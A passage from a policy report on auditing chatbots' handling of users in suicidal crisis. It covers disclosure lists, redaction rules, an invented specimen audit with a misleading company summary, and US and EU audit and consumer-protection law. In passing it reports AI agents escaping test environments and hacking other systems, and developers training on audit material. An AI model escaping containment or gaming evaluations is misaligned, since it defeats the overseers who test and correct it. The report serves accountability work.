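The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, completed *Best Practice* in July 2026. The document is the closest thing to an international standard for recording such details. It covers automated tests of what models can do, but excludes tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which make up most of a crisis audit. Much of its advice still applies. Evaluators should record the model version, the settings and whether safeguards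 were on, and keep full logs of the test conversations and the automated judge's decisions. They should also report uncertainty, check the judge against human scores on a representative sample, and disclose any signs that the model recognised the test.

The network also advises evaluators to calculate final results only from test items they did not use while refining the test. If an auditor rewrites a simulated user's messages until ChatGPT gives harmful advice, then counts that user in the final results, the failure rate will be too high. As a starting point, the network suggests setting aside 20–30% of items for the final run.

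### The disclosure list

A report on crisis handling should cover 14 items.

| Item | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | The app, the model version, the settings and the active safeguards | A result for one version may be wrong for the next |
| Dates | When testing began and ended, and when the findings expire | Companies change their apps without notice |
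| Access | What the auditor requested, what the company provided and what it refused | A refusal shows which claims nobody has checked |
| Conditions | The length of the conversations, how openly users expressed distress, and whether memory was on | A model that handles a blunt disclosure may miss a hint |
| User groups and languages | Ages, countries and languages, with separate results for each | An average can hide a group that the app serves badly |
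| Definition of failure | The scoring rules, some borderline examples and how often the scorers disagreed | A looser definition produces a lower failure rate |
| Main rates | Counts and margins of error for detection, harmful help, referral and escalation | An app can detect danger and still give a number that nobody answers |
| Long conversations | The same rates at several lengths | Short tests can miss faults that build up |
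| False alarms | How often the app treated a safe user as being in danger | A company can raise its detection rate by flagging everyone |
| Real-world incidents | The number of serious cases, the period and how the company found them | Simulated users won't expose every fault |
| Human review and notification | Who reads flagged conversations, how soon, and what leads them to alert a parent or the police | Users should know who may read their messages and what could follow |
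| Unresolved findings | Faults without a fix and results without an explanation | Readers may otherwise assume that the company has fixed everything |
| Developer's response | Its objections, its fixes and whether the auditor has retested them | Readers can judge a dispute only if they see both sides |
| Funding and conflicts | Who chose and paid the auditor, and the auditor's ties to the developer and its competitors | Readers have to decide how far to trust evidence they can't see |

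Brundage and colleagues also want the auditor to state the assurance level, make recommendations and explain anything the audit left out. Readers should draw different conclusions about a gap depending on whether the auditor ran out of time or the company refused.

A report should give the raw count and margin of error for every rate. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, an article by Canada's AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better. Many crisis results come from even smaller samples, such as the few dozen test accounts that can receive a parental alert.

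Overall rates can also hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose an auditor runs 900 conversations in English and 100 in Spanish, and the app mishandles 5% of the English conversations and 40% of the Spanish ones. The overall failure rate is 8.5%, which describes neither group. The international network recommends averages for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. A crisis report should therefore give the result for the worst-served group next to the average.

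Incident counts are the easiest item to misread, because a company that makes it easy to complain will receive more complaints. The report should explain how the company looks for incidents and give the number of incidents per million users. It should also state whether the auditor could check that the list of incidents was complete.

### What to publish and what to restrict

The public report should cover all 14 items, but some details belong in a restricted version. These include the filter's exact thresholds, prompts that reliably get the app to give suicide methods, and the names of staff involved in a decision. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. Giving regulators a copy matters most when the findings are bad, since a board might prefer to keep those private.

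Neither version of the report should include users' conversations. A regulator that wants to check the clinicians' scoring can read a sample of them in the secure room.

Deciding whether to publish simulated conversations is harder, because developers can train on whatever the auditor publishes. ISED recommends withholding some and warns that a developer could use the published conversations to generate similar ones, so withholding only a few would achieve little. The auditor should still explain how clinicians wrote and checked the withheld conversations, and publish some invented examples.

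The developer can still get test items that an auditor leaves out of the report, because every message the auditor sends through ChatGPT reaches OpenAI's servers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding canary data to the test, which is distinctive text that the auditor can later look for in a new model's output. If the model can complete the text, the company has probably trained it on the test.

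Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company could publish a summary of the report, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Having the auditor write the summary would be safer. A company's draft can be accurate in every sentence and still emphasize the wrong things, and an auditor who only has to approve it may let that pass.

### Redactions that can't hide a bad result

A redaction may hide how to reproduce a fault or who was involved, but it should never hide that the fault exists, how often it occurred or how serious it was. For example, "the app gave a suicide method in 4 of 300 conversations after [redacted]" is acceptable, but "the app gave a suicide method in [redacted] conversations" is not, because it hides how often the fault occurred.

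Readers still have to trust that nobody removed an entire finding. The auditor can give them good reason to do so in five steps:

1. Publish a numbered list of questions before testing starts, and give any later question a new number.
2. Report a verdict for every number: passed, failed, inconclusive or not tested.
3. List every redaction with its reason, its end date and the question it affects.
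4. Ask someone outside both organisations to compare the full and public versions and confirm that the verdicts match.
5. Publish a hash of the full report, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits it.

Suppose the list has 40 questions, and the report gives 29 passes, seven failures, one inconclusive result and three questions not tested. These add up to 40, so no question was left out. If they added up to 38, readers would know to ask about the other two. A regulator that later obtains the full report can use the hash to confirm that it is the version the auditor finished.

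None of this helps if the auditor leaves out a question, but publishing the list of questions early gives critics a chance to point out the gap while the auditor can still fill it. If a question's wording would give away the test, the auditor can publish a general description and deposit the exact wording with a regulator. Where the auditor and the company can't agree on a redaction, Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration.

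### What developers and evaluators disclose now

Published reports have usually described the test much more fully than the circumstances in which it took place. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. Each report received 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it covered each topic. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid. Thirteen reports had no information on access, and 17 had none on the auditors' selection or pay.

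Those scores measure how much a report disclosed, not how good the evaluation was. They are also out of date for some evaluators, such as METR, whose 2026 reviews of Anthropic disclosed the company's veto, the redactions and the free tokens.

Developers report many of their own safety tests in system cards, which they publish alongside their models. The self-harm scores in OpenAI's October 2025 system card addendum measure only whether a reply avoided forbidden content, not whether it offered useful help, whether the crisis banner appeared, or how often ChatGPT treated a novelist as suicidal.

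*Mental Health Concern Recognition* (2026), from a smaller company called October, reports a test of whether a chatbot called Luna recognises possible delusions or psychosis without reinforcing them. The company gives the evaluation date and the number of cases, notes that its moderation system intercepted none of them, and says the result applies only to the scenarios and configuration it tested. All 100 cases passed, giving a headline figure of 100%. If the cases were independent, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

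Transluce's crisis study comes closest to disclosing everything on the list. Anyone who disagrees with its definition of a failure can rescore the published transcripts and calculate new rates. Transluce also describes how it checked its simulated users and automated judges, using human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymised data about real use. It also published an AEF-1 disclosure, but an evaluator could complete one without mentioning parental alerts or human review. The company itself has to disclose how many serious complaints it has received and how quickly its staff act on them, because simulated conversations can't show either.

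### What California and New York require

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to publish some of this information. A company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website.

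From 1 July 2027, companies must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report must contain:

- the number of crisis referrals the chatbot issued in the previous calendar year
- the company's protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- its protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions with the user.

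Companies must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law doesn't define these methods or require companies to report their error rates. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

It is not entirely clear which products the law covers. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. CalMatters (2025) reported that the law would apply to companies that offer chatbots such as ChatGPT, but a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with apps explicitly marketed as companions. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Many people use ChatGPT for more than that, so the exemption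 probably doesn't apply to it.

A count of referrals is very weak evidence of how well a chatbot handles crises. Suppose two companies each report 100,000 referrals to the state. At the first, 110,000 conversations involved a real crisis, and the chatbot gave a referral in 95,000 of them and in 5,000 other conversations that didn't need one. At the second, 500,000 conversations involved a real crisis, and the chatbot gave a referral in 60,000 of them and in 40,000 other conversations that didn't need one. The first company's chatbot gave a referral in 86% of the conversations that needed one, and the second company's did so in 12%.

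The companies couldn't add the missing figures to those reports either, because SB 243 limits the reports to "only the information listed". They would have to publish the figures elsewhere. The data will also be old, because the first reports will cover 2026 and some of the conversations will have taken place 18 months before the reports are due.

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required regular audits by an independent third party. Companies would also have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide. The final law has none of these requirements. ArcaMax reports that Common Sense Media and another child-safety group withdrew their support over what they called "industry-friendly exemptions", while the industry group TechNet still opposed the bill.

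Another California bill, AB 1988, would fill part of the gap. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the April 2026 version. If a user made two credible statements about self-harm or harming others within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop the conversation until a human moderator had reviewed it. Companies would have to record every such statement they detected, every pause and every action they took, and report this information annually from 2028. The reports would tell the public something about human review but would still omit crises that the detector missed. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom signed more child-safety bills in September, including limits on chatbot sessions. Anyone preparing a report for California should check how these newer measures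 affect it.

New York's law is narrower. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it illegal to offer an AI companion without a protocol for "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. As in California, the protocol must include a referral to a crisis service. Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* reports that the law took effect on 5 November 2025 and lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. The New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) lists the law's five sections, none of which is about reporting or audits.

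A company can comply with New York's law even if its detector misses many users in crisis, as long as its efforts count as reasonable. Outsiders who think those efforts are unreasonable would have no official figures to support their case.

### A specimen report

ExampleChat, its auditor and all the numbers below are invented.

**How ExampleChat handles users in crisis: public report (INVENTED SPECIMEN)**

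| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Product and version | ExampleChat consumer app, version 4.2, with its default safeguards and memory off |
| Dates | Testing ran from 5 to 30 October 2026. The findings expire on 30 April 2027, or sooner if the company changes the model, filters or age settings. |
| Access | The company provided test accounts, written policies and five staff interviews. It refused access to users' conversations and to its reviewers' decisions. |
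| Conditions | 400 conversations, each with a different simulated user: 300 in crisis and 100 not. Half of each group exchanged 20 messages with the app and half exchanged 80. |
| Users and languages | Adults and 13- to 17-year-olds in the United States, in English only. The annex gives results by age. |
| Definition of failure | "Harmful help" means material that would help the user prepare for suicide or self-harm. Two clinicians scored every conversation, and a third settled 31 disagreements. |
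| Incidents | The company reported 14 serious complaints from April to September, or 0.7 per million users. The auditor could not check whether the list was complete. |
| Human review and notification | Staff read teenagers' flagged conversations and alert a linked parent if they judge the danger to be serious. They do not contact the police. |
| Unresolved findings | Nobody has explained why 16 of 40 parental alerts never arrived. |
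| Developer's response | The company disputes two of the 12 cases of harmful help. It has changed how the app handles farewell notes, but the auditor has not retested it. |
| Funding and conflicts | The company chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee of $400,000 into a third party's account before testing. One team member worked for the company until 2023 and did not score conversations. |
| Redactions | Three, all of prompts that reproduce a fault. All 40 registered questions have a public verdict. |

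| Measure (INVENTED NUMBERS) | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the danger | 264 of 300 (88%) | 84–91% |
| Gave harmful help | 12 of 300 (4%) | 2–7% |
| Gave harmful help in 20-message conversations | 2 of 150 (1.3%) | 0.4–5% |
| Gave harmful help in 80-message conversations | 10 of 150 (6.7%) | 4–12% |
| Referred the user to the right local service | 240 of 300 (80%) | 75–84% |
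| Alerted a linked parent within an hour | 18 of 40 (45%); fastest alert 4 minutes | 31–60% |
| Treated a user who was not in crisis as suicidal | 9 of 100 (9%) | 5–16% |

The company could publish the following summary of the same results without a single false number:

> **Independent audit confirms ExampleChat's strong safety record (INVENTED EXAMPLE)**
>
> Independent auditors examined 400 conversations and found no harmful help in 97% of them, and in 99% of shorter conversations. ExampleChat detected the danger for nearly nine in ten users in crisis. Alerts reached parents in as little as four minutes. The auditors interviewed our staff and reviewed our policies. We have already improved how ExampleChat handles farewell notes.

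The 97% figure includes 100 users who were not in crisis. Among users in crisis, the figure was 96%, and it fell to 93% in longer conversations. The summary gives only the better figure, for shorter conversations, so readers can't see that harmful help was five times as common in longer ones. "As little as four minutes" describes the fastest alert, but more than half the parents received no alert within an hour.

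A reader with only the summary could still see that something was wrong by comparing it with the disclosure list. The summary omits how many of the 400 users were in crisis, what counted as harmful help, the referral rate, false alarms, the product version and the margins of error. It mentions the access the company granted but not the access the company refused, and it describes the auditors as independent without disclosing who paid them. Anyone who notices these gaps should ask for the auditor's own report and treat the summary as advertising until that report arrives.

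## Laws that require outside testing, open companies to inspection or punish false claims

ExampleChat's summary misled readers even though it contained no false numbers. Whether a real company would pay a penalty for such a summary, or for refusing to admit an auditor, depends on which laws apply to it.

Some laws make developers disclose information, some let officials inspect models, and some require outside audits. Nearly all of these laws address catastrophic risks, such as an attack with an AI-designed virus, so they give little help to someone auditing crisis handling. False claims about crisis handling fall mainly under consumer protection law, most of which is much older than chatbots.

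| Measure | What it does | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover crisis handling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety information, and bans false statements about catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Imposes similar duties to disclose | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Lets the European Commission demand information, test models and fine developers | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Only if the harm amounts to a "systemic risk" |
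| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly outside audits | Signed in July 2026 | No |
| California SB 813 | Creates a voluntary system of outside assessment | Signed in September 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Possibly |
| Massachusetts S.3228, section 164 | Would require yearly audits and more frequent outside evaluations | Passed by the Senate only; lapses on 5 January 2027 without a deal | No, apart from a study |
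| California AB 1 | Would put state-assigned evaluators inside companies | Introduced on 7 December 2026 | No |
| Federal FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Would create a regulator able to block dangerous models | None enacted | Unlikely |

### Duties to disclose

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outsiders to assess those risks. They must also publish a report with each new model. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists third-party evaluations among the things these reports summarise. But the law doesn't require these evaluations, so a company that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that.

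*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the thinking behind SB 53, which is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The largest developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. SB 53 does not give independent researchers the right to conduct tests.

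The law also bars developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). According to DLA Piper (2025), the largest developers also may not make such statements about their frameworks, but the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million during debate on the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. The largest fine for one violation is therefore at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue.

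This ban would not cover a false claim about how a chatbot responds to suicidal users. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain types. A chatbot could mishandle thousands of separate conversations with suicidal users without causing a single incident of that size.

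Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's law more closely. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The amended text is the one to check for the RAISE Act's provisions about evaluators or false statements, because earlier versions with different duties are still online.

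### Powers to inspect

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission test general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these don't show whether a company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and implementing rules deal with access to a model's weights and the infrastructure it runs on. The Commission can also require the company to restrict the model or take it off the market under Article 93.

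A company risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it refuses access or gives the Commission misleading information in reply to a request. Misleading the public is not by itself grounds for a fine under these rules.

The Act's strictest duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, lists four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers also have to look for others, including risks to public health. A fault that affected hundreds of thousands of people in crisis might qualify, but someone at the Commission would first have to argue that it does.

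Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the Code requires independent assessments only in certain scenarios. A signatory doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators.

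The Commission's first inquiries under these powers concern AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers these tests. If they are right, the Commission would have little power over what companies do with a model before release, which is when an outside evaluator can most easily prevent harm.

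### Duties to be audited

Illinois has gone furthest in the United States by requiring yearly audits. Its legislature passed the requirement in SB 315 on 29 May 2026, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) calls it the first of its kind. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

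Massachusetts may go further. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment from 23 July, would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had complied with the law's disclosure rules. They would also have to hire outside evaluators at least every 120 days to assess each category of catastrophic risk. The wording of the bill that passed may differ from the amendment.

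The evaluators would get unredacted documents, the company's most capable models, and "reasonable responses" to their questions. The company could make them read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. They would have to report whether they disagreed with any of the company's risk claims and whether its redactions were appropriate. They would publish the report within 30 days of delivering it.

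The yearly audit report would get less protection. The company would publish a redacted copy with a "high-level summary" of the findings. It could still write a summary like ExampleChat's, but readers could check it against the redacted report.

The 120-day limit looks hard to meet. METR needed 78 days to assess one claim at Anthropic, and a Massachusetts evaluation would have to cover every category of catastrophic risk about three times a year. A company could divide the work among several evaluators if enough were available.

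The provision may never become law. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) explains that the Senate put the provision in an economic development bill, which it passed on 24 July. The House had already passed its own version, which had no rules on advanced AI, by 148 votes to 2. Negotiators from both chambers have been trying to agree on a text since 30 July, and the bill dies if they don't finish by 5 January.

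The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal has also divided AI companies, putting Anthropic at odds with other large ones. OpenAI told lawmakers to consider yearly audits like those in Illinois instead and warned against "fragmented oversight", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

California considered mandatory audits before Illinois did. An early draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, a delay meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators removed the requirement in 2025 to address opponents' concerns. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, instead sets up what the Office of Sen. McNerney calls a "voluntary flexible framework" for independent assessment. A companion law, AB 1405,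 creates a state register of AI auditors.

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would bring back compulsory outside checks. The state would assign embedded evaluators to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on developing advanced AI, and companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act*, 2026). Mowshowitz (*RTFB*, 2026) supports the bill and notes that it would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's.

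None of these proposals would require anyone to check how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, an initiative from January 2026, came closer by proposing independent audits of child safety. OpenAI and Common Sense Media backed it jointly after preparing rival ballot measures in California. A proposed initiative has no legal force, but this one could help an auditor negotiate with OpenAI. If the company resists an audit of how it protects teenagers, the auditor can point out that it once backed a legal duty to have one.

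Congress has not passed an audit law either. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

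These three would leave stronger state laws in place, but others would not. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, another discussion draft, would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January, so it is too early for auditors to plan projects around any of these texts.

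### How regulators punish a false claim

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices of nearly every kind. It must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their decisions, but not that the company meant to deceive. The FTC looks at the overall impression a claim creates, so it could still treat ExampleChat's summary as deceptive.

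Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. If a company says tests support the claim, it must have those tests. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its software as 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text. Independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. The FTC barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence but did not fine it. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but if the company later breaks an FTC order, the fine can exceed $50,000 per violation.

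The same power can make a voluntary promise enforceable. A company that advertises its commitment to outside evaluation and then shuts evaluators out may have deceived its customers. The FTC has brought many cases over broken privacy promises on this theory. The theory would be harder to apply to vague wording, such as the White House Accord's pledge to "partner with" outside auditors or evaluators.

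The FTC can also demand internal evidence. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC could use these demands to obtain the internal analysis behind a published figure, which most auditors can only request. The public may never see that analysis, though, because the FTC generally keeps such material confidential.

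State attorneys general enforce similar laws. In December 2025 a group of them wrote to AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot outputs. They asked for independent audits by evaluators who could test systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. The letter had no legal force, but attorneys general can sue, and in January 2026 Kentucky's sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company.

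### What lawsuits can uncover

Families who sue a developer can ask the court to make the company hand over internal documents. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that the company's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both counts could be accurate, and to interpret them a court would need to know what the flags triggered, what the company had tested before release, and who saw the results.

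Courts can order companies to disclose data that no auditor has obtained. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations suing it over copyright. An auditor checking the 65% figure would need only a tiny fraction of that number, but the conversations would have to come from the right months and include people in crisis.

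Court filings can also reveal a company's internal research. In November 2025, filings by American school districts described a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. The districts allege that Meta, Facebook's owner, ended the research and withheld the result. Meta said the study's method was flawed.

Lawsuits are still an unreliable way to check a claim. Judges often keep disclosed documents confidential, at least until trial, and most cases settle before then. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' cases, including one that a court had refused to dismiss on free speech grounds. A settlement may be right for the family, but it can leave the public without the evidence. A bereaved family that sues may also have to hand over its own private messages.

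### Protection for people who report a false claim

Employees are often the first to learn that a safety claim is false. California's SB 53 lets some employees of AI developers report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, they need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk.

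Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it probably doesn't cover embedded evaluators either, because they work for outside organisations. An evaluator's right to go to a regulator therefore has to be in the contract.

A clinician at OpenAI who thought the 65% figure was false could not rely on SB 53 either, since the figure doesn't concern catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, would be more useful because it protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of state or federal law, such as deceptive advertising. It doesn't protect someone who merely thinks the company's standard of care is too low, so the clinician should identify the false statement and the evidence against it. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of consumer protection law and, since August 2026, of the AI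 Act.

### Whether audits should be compulsory

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns that a badly designed audit system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change much. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found that only 18 had published an audit. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law applied to their software.

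The Massachusetts provision addresses CDT's first concern well, because evaluators would examine the most capable models and every category of catastrophic risk. It addresses the second poorly, because for personal injury it provides only for a study of whether the state should license evaluators to assess it. On the third, the rules on redactions and publication favour the public, but the company would still choose and usually pay the evaluator.

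SB 813 would have almost the opposite result. Its voluntary system could cover ordinary harms, such as poor crisis handling, if someone wrote a suitable standard, but companies with something to hide could stay out of it. An early version would also have given certified developers a defence against injury lawsuits, so a weak audit could have left a bereaved family worse off than no audit.

One objection to compulsory audits is that the methods aren't ready. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) concedes that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. Even the clinicians in OpenAI's review often disagreed about which replies were acceptable. But much of an audit doesn't depend on such judgements. An auditor can use existing methods to check whether a parental alert arrived or whether staff ran a promised test. A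 law could begin with these checks and add harder ones later.

CCIA and SIIA (2026), two technology trade associations, raised "practical and implementation concerns" about an earlier Massachusetts proposal. The proposal would have required audits from 1 January 2027 or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer, whichever applied. The Senate amendment allows 180 days, which solves part of the problem but doesn't increase the number of auditors. Waiting for the auditing industry to grow is also a problem, because few people will train as AI auditors while companies can decline to hire them.

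Cost is a weak objection to audits for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is about 0.1% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 15% to 30% for a companion app that earns $2 million. Legislators could exempt small companies, but a lonely teenager is no safer on a small app. It would be better to require a cheaper automated test, such as VERA-MH, and a full audit only if the results are bad.

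The worry about capture is harder to answer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the White House Accord's provisions on independent assessment and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. Bak-Coleman regards the existing evaluations as "clearly captured" by the industry, and a law that forced every developer to buy one could entrench the same evaluators. AB 1 would partly address this by having the state, rather than the companies, assign evaluators. Mowshowitz rejects the related complaint that such bills help the largest AI companies against their rivals, because AB 1's main restrictions apply only to the largest companies.

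Compulsory audits could also give people false reassurance. A developer might pass its Illinois audit, advertise itself as "independently audited" and leave parents to assume that someone had checked how its chatbot talks to their children. The best remedy is a plain statement of what the audit covered, at the top of every report and in every advertisement that mentions the audit. The Massachusetts amendment requires such a statement in the evaluators' reports when a company divides the work among several evaluators, but requiring one every time would be more useful.

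### One false claim under California and EU law

Suppose ExampleChat's website promises, "If your teenager is in danger, we alert you within an hour." The auditor found that only 18 of 40 alerts met that limit. The company has read the report but has left the promise online.

California's SB 53 doesn't apply, because a missed alert isn't a catastrophic risk. SB 243, the state's chatbot law, requires a protocol for suicidal users but doesn't set how quickly an alert must reach a parent. The Attorney General would therefore turn to advertising law. Section 17508 of the Business and Professions Code lets the Attorney General write to ExampleChat and demand evidence for the claim within a year of the claim's last appearance. If ExampleChat can't produce any, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop the claim.

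ExampleChat might argue that the promise was general safety information rather than advertising. That defence would probably fail, because the promise describes a product feature to the people choosing the product. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that even a company's public statements about conditions in its factories could count as commercial speech. An announcement on a company blog, such as OpenAI's from October 2025, could well also qualify.

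The state can then seek up to $2,500 per violation under its unfair competition law and up to another $2,500 under its false advertising law. If 20,000 Californian parents linked their accounts while the promise was online, and the court counted each parent as one violation, the maximum would be $50 million under each law. Courts often award much less. The false advertising law covers claims that a company knew, or should have known, were untrue. The auditor's report would be important evidence of that knowledge, because ExampleChat can hardly argue that it didn't know after reading the report.

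Parents can sue under these two laws only if they lost money or property, so a parent who paid for a subscription because of the promise has a case, but a parent with a free account may not. If a teenager died after an alert failed to arrive, the family could sue for wrongful death and ask for the alert logs. They would have to persuade the court that a timely alert would probably have saved the teenager.

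Suppose ExampleChat makes the same promise in several EU countries. The AI Act's inspection powers are poorly suited to this case because the fault lies in the alert software, not in a general-purpose model. ExampleChat may not have built the model it uses. If ExampleChat gave the Commission a false answer about the alerts, the Commission could fine it for that answer only if ExampleChat was the provider of a general-purpose model.

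The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits much better because it bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, including its risks and the results of tests on it. A national authority or court can require ExampleChat to prove the promise is accurate, and can treat it as false if the proof is missing or too weak. When authorities in several countries act together against a widespread violation, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries.

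A bereaved family in the EU may soon have a stronger case than one in California. A new Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. If the family presents a plausible claim, the court can order ExampleChat to disclose its alert logs. If ExampleChat refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

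## Choosing, paying and checking the auditors

Even where a law requires an audit, the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. ExampleChat couldn't withhold its auditor's fee over a bad finding, but it could hire a different auditor the next year.

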